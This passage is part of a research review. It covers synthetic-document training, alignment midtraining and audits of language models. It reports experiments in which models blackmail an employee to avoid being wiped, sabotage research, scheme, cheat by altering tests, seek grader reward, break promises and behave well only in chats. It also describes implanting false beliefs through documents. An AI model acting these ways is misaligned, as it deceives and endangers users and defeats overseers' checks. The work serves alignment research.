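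With Claude's constitution, by contrast, Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents than with chats. They tried several styles of document, including descriptions of what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and of how Claude tends to behave. Every style beat its chat version on factual recall and on a test for made-up answers. On open-ended questions about Claude's values, the documents did only slightly better.

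Slocum and colleagues ran a third comparison, with their false claims. The table sets the studies side by side.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texts compared** | Short questions and answers; long articles | Documents; the same documents as replies to a user's question | Documents; chats that support the same claim |
| **Model before training** | Gemini 1.5, already an assistant | A base model, with some chat training afterwards | Llama 3.3 70B, already an assistant |
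| **Tests** | Direct questions, gaps in articles, reasoning problems | Recall, made-up answers, open-ended questions about values | Several tests of whether the model accepts the claim |
| **Better format** | Questions and answers, except for reasoning | Documents, clearly on recall and slightly on open-ended questions | Documents if the model learns only from the assistant's replies; no difference if it learns from both sides |

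The first two studies made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' example of an "article" is a chat in which a user asks about a rare shrub and the assistant gives a long reply. The fact to be learned is one of more than a dozen figures in that reply. This is much closer to Kutasov and colleagues' chat version than to their documents. So in both studies, long chat replies taught facts badly. They did worse than short answers in Zhao and colleagues' study and worse than ordinary documents in Kutasov and colleagues' study. Neither study compared short answers with ordinary documents.

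Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest why short answers work. A long article, like their fixed-order biographies, contains many clues to a fact besides the name. A short question contains little except the name and what the user wants to know about it, and a model tested with direct questions gets only that information too.

The amount of text may also matter. Zhao and colleagues studied datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect different trends with much more training text, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per claim.

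The result with Llama is also relevant to why documents did better for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues cite Slocum and colleagues as finding the same advantage for documents, but Slocum and colleagues found it only when they followed the usual practice of training on just the assistant's side of the chats. When they trained on both sides, chats did as well as documents.

This is some evidence against the suggestion that chats teach a model that the assistant makes things up, because the assistant made the same claims in both cases. Predicting the whole text, as in pretraining, may help, or the user's messages may have added useful material. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents worked better. A firm with a few facts that users will ask about directly has good reason to train on short questions and answers. For a long handbook, the evidence somewhat favours documents,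 or chats in which the model learns to predict both sides.

### Statements against existing knowledge and examples

Whether a model takes up a claim also depends on how strongly it already favours a different answer. Before training models on false claims, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer compared with the true one. This measure accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well the training worked on most of their tests. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility predicted the outcome less well.

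The models typically began to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though blatantly false claims needed more. For more plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set of documents worked almost as well as using a larger set. But for one of the hardest claims, acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when training used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

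Training examples can also conflict with a statement. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on examples in which it always refused questions about health problems, such as an infected ear, and always helped with broken objects, such as a chair. They left some body parts out of the examples and, for some of these, added statements that the model should give advice, each in 200 wordings. So the examples implied that it should refuse a question about, say, a hip, while the statements said it should answer.

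They measured the effect of the statements as

log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with the statements − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without them

where "Sure" and "Sorry" are the words that began every helpful answer and every refusal. They also included statements in favour of refusing, and reversed the sign for those. On average, the statements shifted the model's predictions in the intended direction by 0.58, with a margin of error of 0.36. Meinke and Evans equate this with raising the chance of a helpful answer from 1% to 3%. That seems too generous, because a shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which turns 1% into 1.8%. Either way, the model would still refuse almost every time.

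Adding statements that correctly described the examples did not help, and the shift was then 0.42. By contrast, when Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of invented chatbots, adding demonstrations that matched the descriptions improved the results. The results may differ because no example in their experiment contradicted the descriptions of the chatbots the model had to imitate.

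To study how model size matters, Meinke and Evans trained GPT-3 models to write short profiles of teachers. In one version, about 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women. The models were also trained on statements that contradicted this pattern for countries missing from the examples, such as a statement that women hold most teaching jobs in a certain European country. These statements had a small but systematic effect even on a model with 330 million weights, and the effect grew surprisingly little up to 175 billion weights. Further tests ruled out that the models were only matching keywords in the prompt to keywords in the statements.

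Meinke and Evans leave open whether a model recalls the statement when it answers or had already drawn the conclusion during training. Their models are also old now, and none could write out its reasoning before answering, so a current model might give a statement more weight.

The measured shift would matter more where the examples leave a model undecided. If a statement always multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would raise a 1% chance to less than 2% but a 50% chance to 64%. The firm's signature rule might therefore visibly affect an invoice for 650 if the old records contained none of that size. If the records showed dozens of them with one signature, a statement of this strength would hardly change the model's drafts.

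## Whether documents about rules change conduct

A model that has learned that a rule exists may still not follow it. In Meinke and Evans's experiments, statements about how to behave had little effect on the behaviour of models whose training examples conflicted with them, but those statements were short and the models are now old. AI companies have since tried a more ambitious method, alignment midtraining, which trains a model on a large collection of documents describing how an AI should behave. They hope that the model will then behave well even in situations that none of its later examples cover.

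### Claude and its constitution

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic wrote their documents in response to a failure seen in one fictional test. In the test, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

The researchers think Claude was relying on what it had learned in pretraining, which included plenty of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so it had little guidance for acting on its own with tools. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a fictional cancer research project much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

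They therefore tried to change what the model expected of AIs. Some documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, not always favourably. Others were stories about AIs that acted in line with the constitution, with narration that gave the characters' reasons. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers trained base models on the documents and then on a general set of chats. A large collection that emphasised stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as they added text, up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried.

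Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. This is evidence that the models did more than memorise the text, since memorisation alone could have improved recall without changing conduct. But the models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, and a model trained on more stories about decent AIs might improve on all three tests without using the constitution to decide anything.

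Kutasov and colleagues also expected that a model with a detailed picture of Claude's character would need examples of only part of that character. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) provided a precedent. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a concealed aim for auditors to find, and it extended a trait described in its training documents to cases it had not been trained on.

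Models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning. The researchers took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and trained them all further on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. However, these tasks encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. The researchers do not claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

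The models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that they had not fully applied the documents to themselves. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model can evidently learn Claude's values as facts about someone called Claude.

Training on examples also changed conduct, but the size of the effect depended heavily on what the examples contained. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in these conversations also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of chats, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, reduced it to about 1%. Much of the improvement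 therefore seems to have come from the reasons, which did not have to be presented in documents.

### A docket with two answers

Baines and colleagues tested whether alignment midtraining still works when the later training is less helpful. Their models read about the invented charter for trading ships, then acted as dispatch clerks who chose a crew for each voyage. Under the charter, the choice depends on qualifications and whose turn it is, and there is no rule about price. A clerk trying to maximise profit would take the cheapest crew.

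The docket below is adapted from one of theirs, with different numbers. The voyage needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and requires knowledge of tides, which all three crews have. The price is the fixed charges plus the daily rate for each sailor.

| Crew | Skill | Voyages this week | Voyages this year | Fixed charges | Daily rate | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
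| Kest | 5 | 2 | 7 | 105 | 20 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 1 | 5 | 120 | 14 | 330 |
| Ilyan | 4 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 12 | 270 |

Under the charter, a crew's skill must be at least equal to the difficulty, so Uvara does not qualify. Kest gets the job because it has had fewer voyages this year than Ilyan. A clerk who looks only at price picks Ilyan. Kest costs one and a half times as much as Ilyan, which is about the average difference in the researchers' tests.

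If Kest's daily rate were 10, its total would be 255 and both policies would choose it. The researchers call such a docket ambiguous. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents and then on 8,192 ambiguous dockets, each answered with just the name of a crew. For other versions, the documents were about profit-maximising clerks or were just ordinary text. They then gave the models dockets for which the two policies choose different crews. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 (2%) of the training dockets with ones whose answers fit only one of the policies.

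The table shows how often each version chose the charter's crew, as a percentage of all its decisions.

| Documents in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour price | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About maximising profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

The first column is good evidence that documents can affect conduct. All three versions learned from identical examples, but one followed the charter 90% of the time and another 5%. The second column is the main reason for doubt, because 164 short answers almost cancelled the effect of 190 million tokens about the charter. Increasing that to a billion tokens raised the rate at which the model followed the charter only from 13% to 17%. The third column shows that a few examples can have a large effect on their own. A model that had never read about the charter followed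 it 77% of the time after seeing 164 dockets that only the charter could explain.

Baines and colleagues describe the reversal as working in both directions, but it was weaker for the model that had read about profit. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, that model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38% of the time. Each number in the table comes from a single training run.

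The figure of 2% makes the reversal look stranger than it is. Suppose a learner considers only these two policies. After training on n informative dockets, its odds are

(charter : price) after = (charter : price) before × rⁿ

where r is how probable each observed answer is under the charter, divided by how probable it is under the price policy. For an ambiguous docket, r is 1, so 8,000 of them change nothing. If the documents left the learner with odds of 9 to 1 for the charter, and r is one half for each docket that favours price, four such dockets are enough to make price the better bet. The model saw 164. Every time the policies disagreed in its training, the clerk took the cheaper crew, and a sensible newcomer to the office would probably do the same.

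But this cannot be the whole explanation. In another version of the experiment, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured price and the rest were ambiguous. The examples were then balanced, so the documents should have determined which one the model followed, yet most of their benefit disappeared.

The examples also changed how much price affected the model's choices. After only ambiguous examples, the model that had read about the charter kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. After the 164 examples that favoured price, it chose the charter's crew less often as the price difference grew. But it could still answer questions about the charter, and it stated a preference for following rules over making money about as often as before.

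Versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. Telling these models to follow the charter by name did not significantly improve their compliance. They followed it much more often only when the prompt contained the rules themselves.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A firm has less need for a handbook if it can demonstrate every rule in it, so it is more useful to ask whether a model follows the two charter clauses that appeared in the documents but never decided a training example. One of these clauses bars any crew that has already completed three voyages that week. Suppose a fourth crew, Jorra, joins the docket above with a skill of 5, four voyages this year and three this week. Kest is still the correct choice under the charter, but a model that follows every clause except the weekly limit would choose Jorra.

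Here, every example the researchers gave the models followed the charter and ruled out the price policy. The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they had read any documents. On dockets decided by the other two clauses, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma 3 model's from 26% to 37%. So the models used rules they had only read about, but GLM-4.5-Air still broke those rules about half the time, and the Gemma model did so more often.

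Even these gains depended partly on examples. Many of the documents included worked cases, such as a memo in which four crews are tied and the clerk has to compare how often each has deferred a voyage. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the gains shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with a smaller Gemma model, they removed the worked cases for every clause and then trained the model on ambiguous dockets. It chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked cases and 22% when it had read nothing about the charter. This roughly fits Ryle's view that maxims help learners alongside examples and practice.

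In a second invented world, documents initially did much better. Baines and colleagues made up Python 4, a version of Python with odd rules. For instance, every line must end in two semicolons, and the word "and" must be in capitals when it joins two conditions. The models read documents about eight such rules. The researchers then trained them on programs that used four of the rules and never called for the other four. The table shows how often the models followed each group of rules in problems that each tested one rule.

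| Model | Rules | Documents only | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Demonstrated | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Only described | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | Demonstrated | 39% | 91% | 88% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | Only described | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | Demonstrated | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | Only described | 48% | 25% | 9% |

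Models that were not trained on documents about Python 4 almost never followed the rules in the second group, so the documents clearly changed how the models wrote code. Training on the examples then undid much of this change, even though the examples contradicted none of the rules. Perhaps the models learned to write programs like those in the examples, which didn't need a capitalised "AND" and so never contained one. If so, a firm could make its models less likely to follow one part of the handbook by training them thoroughly on another.

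### Quoting the charter and choosing by price

Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so Baines and colleagues also tried it in place of example answers. They rewarded a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights for correct choices on ambiguous dockets, where following either policy earns the reward. Without written reasoning, models that had read different documents behaved much alike, choosing the cheaper crew slightly more than half the time. Reading about the charter made a difference of only about 8 percentage points.

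Some models could also reason in writing. Midtraining on documents about the charter had made these models moderately more likely to follow it, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning slightly reduced this effect. In their reasoning, they often used the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted word for word phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but then picked the cheapest crew.

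This resembles the case of a model that recites the signature rule but prepares the invoice with one signature, except that here the model recalled the rule without being asked. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the clauses it needed to answer or was ignoring them. More documents would probably help only if it had forgotten them.

Reinforcement learning had better results with the described rules of Python 4. A reasoning model practised writing programs and could run them to see whether they worked. Its use of the described rules rose during training but levelled off at around 20%, compared with over 70% for the demonstrated rules.

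### Stories about other AIs

Pretraining data includes many texts about AIs that deceive or disobey. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on an extra 5.5 billion tokens of news articles, research papers, stories and lectures in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and acted well, and another on text about AIs that acted badly.

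The tests were 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one, it designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. On questions related to the documents, a model with no extra documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and one that had read documents about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had not just memorised answers.

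Bad examples had much less effect than good ones. Training on text about misbehaving AIs raised the first figure from 45% to 51% and left the second at 40%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the figures to 31% and 22%, but the model did better still with good examples.

After ordinary assistant training, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time when the prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. Developers may not need to add these documents early. Adding about 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining gave a final rate of 15%, close to the 13% from including them throughout. But the study did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and its test, choosing between two described actions, is much easier than acting well over a long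 task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) fills both gaps. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues used three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had sold to the public. They trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about misbehaving ones, using about 340 million tokens from the same collection. The third copy received no such documents. They then trained all three to reason, using examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

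On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though they all did better than Tice and colleagues' models and differed less from one another. In chats, the two copies that had read documents mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy that had read about misbehaving AIs did better than the one that had read about well-behaved ones. On tasks where the models worked as agents, such as programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

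### Where the studies differ

The table compares the main experiments on how documents affect conduct.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Baines and colleagues, ships | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | Discussions of a constitution and stories about AIs; up to about 350 million tokens | Descriptions and worked cases of an invented charter; mostly 190 million tokens | Accounts of AIs making good choices; 5.5 billion tokens | Accounts from the same collection; 340 million tokens |
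| **Later training** | General chats, then rewards for harmless behaviour | General chats, then dockets | General chats and pairs of better and worse answers | Reasoning, mathematics and code, with no safety training |
| **Test of conduct** | Dilemmas with a chance to blackmail or sabotage | Dockets where charter and price disagree | Questions with two possible actions | The same questions, chats and agent tasks |
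| **Result** | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted | 90% followed the charter, but 13% after a few contrary examples | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% | Small effect on the questions, little or none on agent tasks |

Anthropic and OpenAI may have got different results because they used different kinds of document. The amount of text cannot explain the difference, since both used around 350 million tokens. OpenAI's documents described AIs in particular situations, often as named characters. Anthropic's also discussed general principles and linked them to Claude. A model that has read why certain conduct is right may have more to draw on in an unfamiliar situation than one that has read what an AI called Astra did in a data centre. OpenAI lists documents about a model's own specification among the things still to try.

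But some of the disagreement may come from what each company compared. OpenAI also ran a blackmail test and, as in Anthropic's, the copy of the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did better than the copy that had skipped the documents. The copy that had read about AIs behaving badly also did better, though by less. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could then learn good conduct more efficiently from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared its models with ones that had not read the documents, so part of the fall from 65% to 19% could have come from reading about AI ethics in general rather than from what the constitution says. A comparison with documents about a different, worse constitution would help to settle this.

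Later training is probably the most important difference between these studies. The benefit of the documents lasted when Anthropic went on to reward harmless behaviour, mostly faded when OpenAI trained for mathematics and code, and nearly vanished when Baines and colleagues added examples that favoured price. *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that reading a constitution had good effects in several settings, but weaker ones when models had to resist active pressure or faced conflict after later training.

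Companies also combine documents with other methods, so testing documents alone may underestimate what they contribute. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) therefore uses documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning together to teach its models a constitution of several rules, then rewards the models for misbehaviour.

Baines and colleagues themselves provided the closest thing to an independent check on the favourable evidence by repeating two experiments from Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining*. In one, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights was trained on documents about a specification for its behaviour, then on almost 10,000 examples of reasoning that followed the specification. Without the documents or examples, the model misbehaved in about 67% of dilemmas similar to Anthropic's. The examples alone reduced this to 44%, and documents and examples together reduced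 it to 6%. This effect was large, and researchers with no stake in the method found it using realistic tests of conduct. With a newer Qwen model, however, examples alone reduced the rate to 14%, and adding documents reduced it only to 11%.

The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples with ones that violated the specification. Misconduct in the older Qwen model rose from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents and from 44% to 65% if it had not, so the documents still cut misconduct by about half. But this increase is more worrying than the one with the dockets, because here the other 98% of the examples actively supported the specification. When 20% of the examples violated the specification, misconduct in the model that had read the documents was back at 67%.

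The other experiment was the one with cheeses, where the documents attributed the model's preferences either to affordability or to a liking for American things. Such documents could make a model more pro-American even without any chats about cheese. To show that they change what the model learns from the chats, there has to be an extra effect from the combination. If T is how strongly a model shows the trait, with D for documents and C for chats, the condition is

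T(D and C) − T(C only) − T(D only) + T(neither) > 0

For example, if T is 0.2 with neither documents nor chats, 0.4 with documents only, 0.3 with chats only and 0.7 with both, the sum is 0.2. Baines and colleagues calculated this sum for two traits in each of six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The model with the largest extra effect for affordability had none for America. So documents sometimes change how a model interprets its later examples, but nobody can yet predict in which models.

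### New associations and old ones

Two studies from September 2026 suggest that whether documents change conduct depends partly on what the model already associates with the subject. Models that learn to cheat for higher rewards in training can become harmful in unrelated ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with bad character. Developers can prevent this by telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable in that setting. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) put this permission in midtraining documents instead. Their models then described cheating favourably and were more approving of their own cheating, but they still became broadly harmful once reinforcement learning had taught them to cheat. Putting the permission in the prompt prevented this in the same setting.

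Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer what a model learned later when they gave it a new association. Documents meant to override an existing association, such as the link between cheating and bad character, mostly failed or had unpredictable effects.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary so that it would carry no existing associations. Their documents used the token as the name of a special mode in which AIs may misbehave for research, and said that the same AIs behave normally elsewhere. After training a model with 120 billion weights on these documents, the researchers trained it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, using a prompt that placed it in this mode. When tested without the token, the model gave such advice 21% of the time, compared with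 49% for a model that had been given the same prompt in training but had not been trained on the documents. It misbehaved in other ways 17% of the time, compared with 41% for the other model.

The documents had therefore affected how widely the model applied a bad habit it learned later. But the result did not hold up well in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the misconduct even without the token. Openly asking for bad advice in the training prompt also reduced the dangerous advice more than the documents did. Documents can also fail when their content is new to the model. The ship charter was new to the models that read it, and 164 dockets were enough to override it, although a preference for the cheaper of two offers was not new to them.

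## What this means for specifying, auditing and restricting models

Companies write rules for their models, question them about those rules, test what goals they have, and delete dangerous text from their training data. Each practice depends on assumptions about how models learn information, and the experiments support some of these assumptions much better than others.

### Writing the rule down

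A company that relies on a written rule to govern its model makes four assumptions:

1. The model learns the rule.
2. It applies the rule to cases that nobody foresaw.
3. Later training leaves the rule in force.
4. The model gives the rule priority when something else pulls against it.

If all four are true, the model will act as the rule requires. There is good evidence that models learn such rules. The model that Baines and colleagues trained on the shipping charter retained the charter's clauses, including the two that the fine-tuning examples left out, even after it learned to choose mostly by price.

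Applying the rule to unforeseen cases is harder, since the best model followed those two clauses only about half the time. Later training is a bigger problem, because 164 contrary examples undid most of what the documents had achieved. Whether the model kept prioritising the charter under pressure also depended on later training, since a higher price deterred it from choosing the charter's crew only after it had seen those examples.

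The assumption about later training therefore looks weakest. It is also the hardest to check, because the model can still recite a rule after it has stopped following it. A company that uses reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks can't be sure that none of them rewards breaking a rule. However, the benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents survived later training that rewarded similar conduct. Baines and colleagues also expect the leading companies to have better methods than the public ones tested in their study.

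Released models can also misbehave under pressure. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out serious misconduct in models from six developers, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some failures the model carried out a harmful request, and in others it pursued motives of its own. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the simulations do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

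### Reasoning about the rule before acting

One reply is that a model could recall a rule when needed and work out what it requires, so the rule wouldn't have to guide the model automatically. OpenAI introduced a training method based on this idea, called deliberative alignment, in 2024.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sets out the procedure. Let π be the relevant policies, p a user's request, c a chain of thought and r the final response. A reasoning model first produces training data from the policies and the request together:

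(π, p) → (c, r)

The developers then train a model to produce the same reasoning and response from the request alone:

p → (c, r)

In OpenAI's version the same model does both. The second step leaves out the policies, so the model has to learn to bring them up itself. If the hypothetical firm used this method, its training data might include an invoice for 730 followed by the thought that invoices above 500 need two signatures. The model would practise recalling the rule when nobody had mentioned signatures. Documents about the rule don't give it that practice. Park and colleagues similarly removed the news before training a model on its own answers.

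Some evidence suggests that explicit reasoning about rules helps. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests a procedure in which a model considers rules about behaviour, then rules about safety, and finally revises its whole answer. The model did worst when it did not reason explicitly about either set of rules. Its performance came closest to that of the full procedure when it skipped only the final revision.

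In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to train models against scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders, the automated processes that score its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats this finding as preliminary support for the worry that such training may teach a model what gets rewarded in a particular setting without changing what it is trying to do. Most of that team also worked on the 2025 test.

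So the reply answers the worry about unforeseen cases better than the worry about priority, because a model can retrieve a rule, reason about it and still decide against it. Some of Baines and colleagues' reasoning models did roughly that when they quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. For a rule as simple as two signatures, the firm would be wise to have ordinary software block any payment that breaks it. Rules that call for judgement are harder to enforce that way.

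### Asking a model about its rules

An auditor could simply ask a model which rules it follows. The reasoning behind such an interview is short:

1. What a model reports about its rules depends on what actually governs its actions.
2. This model reports good rules.
3. So good rules probably govern its actions.

Asking a model whether it endorses its charter can miss changes in how it behaves. Baines and colleagues found that training on examples contrary to the charter changed most of their model's choices, but the model endorsed the charter about as often as it did without those examples. They compare this with a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, in which Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a model, called Hacker-Opus, to seek reward. Hacker-Opus took destructive actions in pursuit of a reward, but looked the same as the comparison model in chat-based evaluations.

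Another Anthropic experiment had a similar outcome, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Researchers used ordinary conversational prompts to give safety training to a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat for reward. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so an audit that tested only conversations would have missed the problem. The article's explanation is that the model behaves when it senses that someone is watching. A simpler explanation is that the safety training covered only conversations, so the model learned to behave well only there.

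Reports are sometimes accurate, as when models trained on gambles called themselves risk-seeking. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a given answer should count. Suppose that 95% of well-behaved models pass an interview and so do 90% of badly behaved ones. The odds that a model is well behaved change as follows:

after a pass: odds × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ odds × 1.06

after a fail: odds × 0.05 / 0.10 = odds × 0.5

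With these made-up figures, passing barely changes the odds, while failing halves them. Real interviews may well be lopsided in the same way, because companies train their models on text about good conduct, which makes good answers likely however the model behaves. When a model's answers describe a bad habit, the auditor has something to investigate.

Reading the model's chain of thought helps, but it also misses cases. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, for reward-seeking. The models reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some transcripts they must have taken such actions without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in around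 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Companies do much more than interview their models before releasing them, but these other checks can also fail. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests of what models do in such situations, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up, in which the model can succeed only by going beyond the systems it has permission to attack.

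### Telling a model something false about its reward

Even a test of conduct may not reveal why a model behaves well. A model that tries to do what its user wants and one that tries to please its grader will act identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

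1. The two kinds of model will act differently if they believe that the grader rewards something the user or developer doesn't want.
2. Researchers can make a model believe this when it is false.
3. The method they use to do so has no other effect that would explain the difference.
4. The model's choice therefore shows whose wishes it follows.

The easiest way to tell a model something false is to put it in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 noticed that a grader's preference differed from the users', concluded that this was a test, and submitted code in the style the users preferred. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to put the claim in the model's weights, leaving only a task in the prompt.

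The first experiments used harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference in Python. Two copies of a model each trained on about 9,200 documents. For the first copy, half of the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks and half described OpenAI leaders who prefer double ones. For the second copy, the preferences were swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how a model behaved, so that the copies could not imitate an example.

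The researchers chose this design after a simpler one failed. The simpler design described only one party's preference, and models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party it was. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences rules out this kind of inference.

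If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often a model uses style f when the grader prefers it and the developer prefers the alternative, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = log [R / (1 − R)]

A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. Using the logit keeps a change visible even when the model already uses a style almost always or almost never.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it scored the grader slightly higher than users for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. They also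 tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by altering the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

The researchers then applied the measure to four versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law. A general improvement in using what the documents taught therefore does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

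The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke the promise, and Δ is calculated from these rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
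|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. It became honest after reading that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred finishing the task. In a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, reading about the grader again had a large effect late in training and a small effect early on.

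This is fairly strong evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. But it comes from a single training run, and from versions of o3 that had not had safety training. The promise task also resembled situations in the documents, which may have made the information easier for the model to use.

The hardest premise to secure is that researchers can make a model believe the false claim. Slocum and colleagues' experiments give it some support, since the false claims they implanted with documents often shaped the models' answers in other contexts and withstood challenge. But in Højmark and colleagues' early experiments, models that gave the implanted fact when asked often failed to use it when programming. The researchers had to leave out two parts of the usual method, which stop a model from bringing up the fact everywhere, and even then the models rarely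 recalled it in some tasks. A model whose behaviour doesn't change may not seek reward, or it may not have recalled the fact, and Højmark and colleagues accept that it would be hard to tell which when testing a new model.

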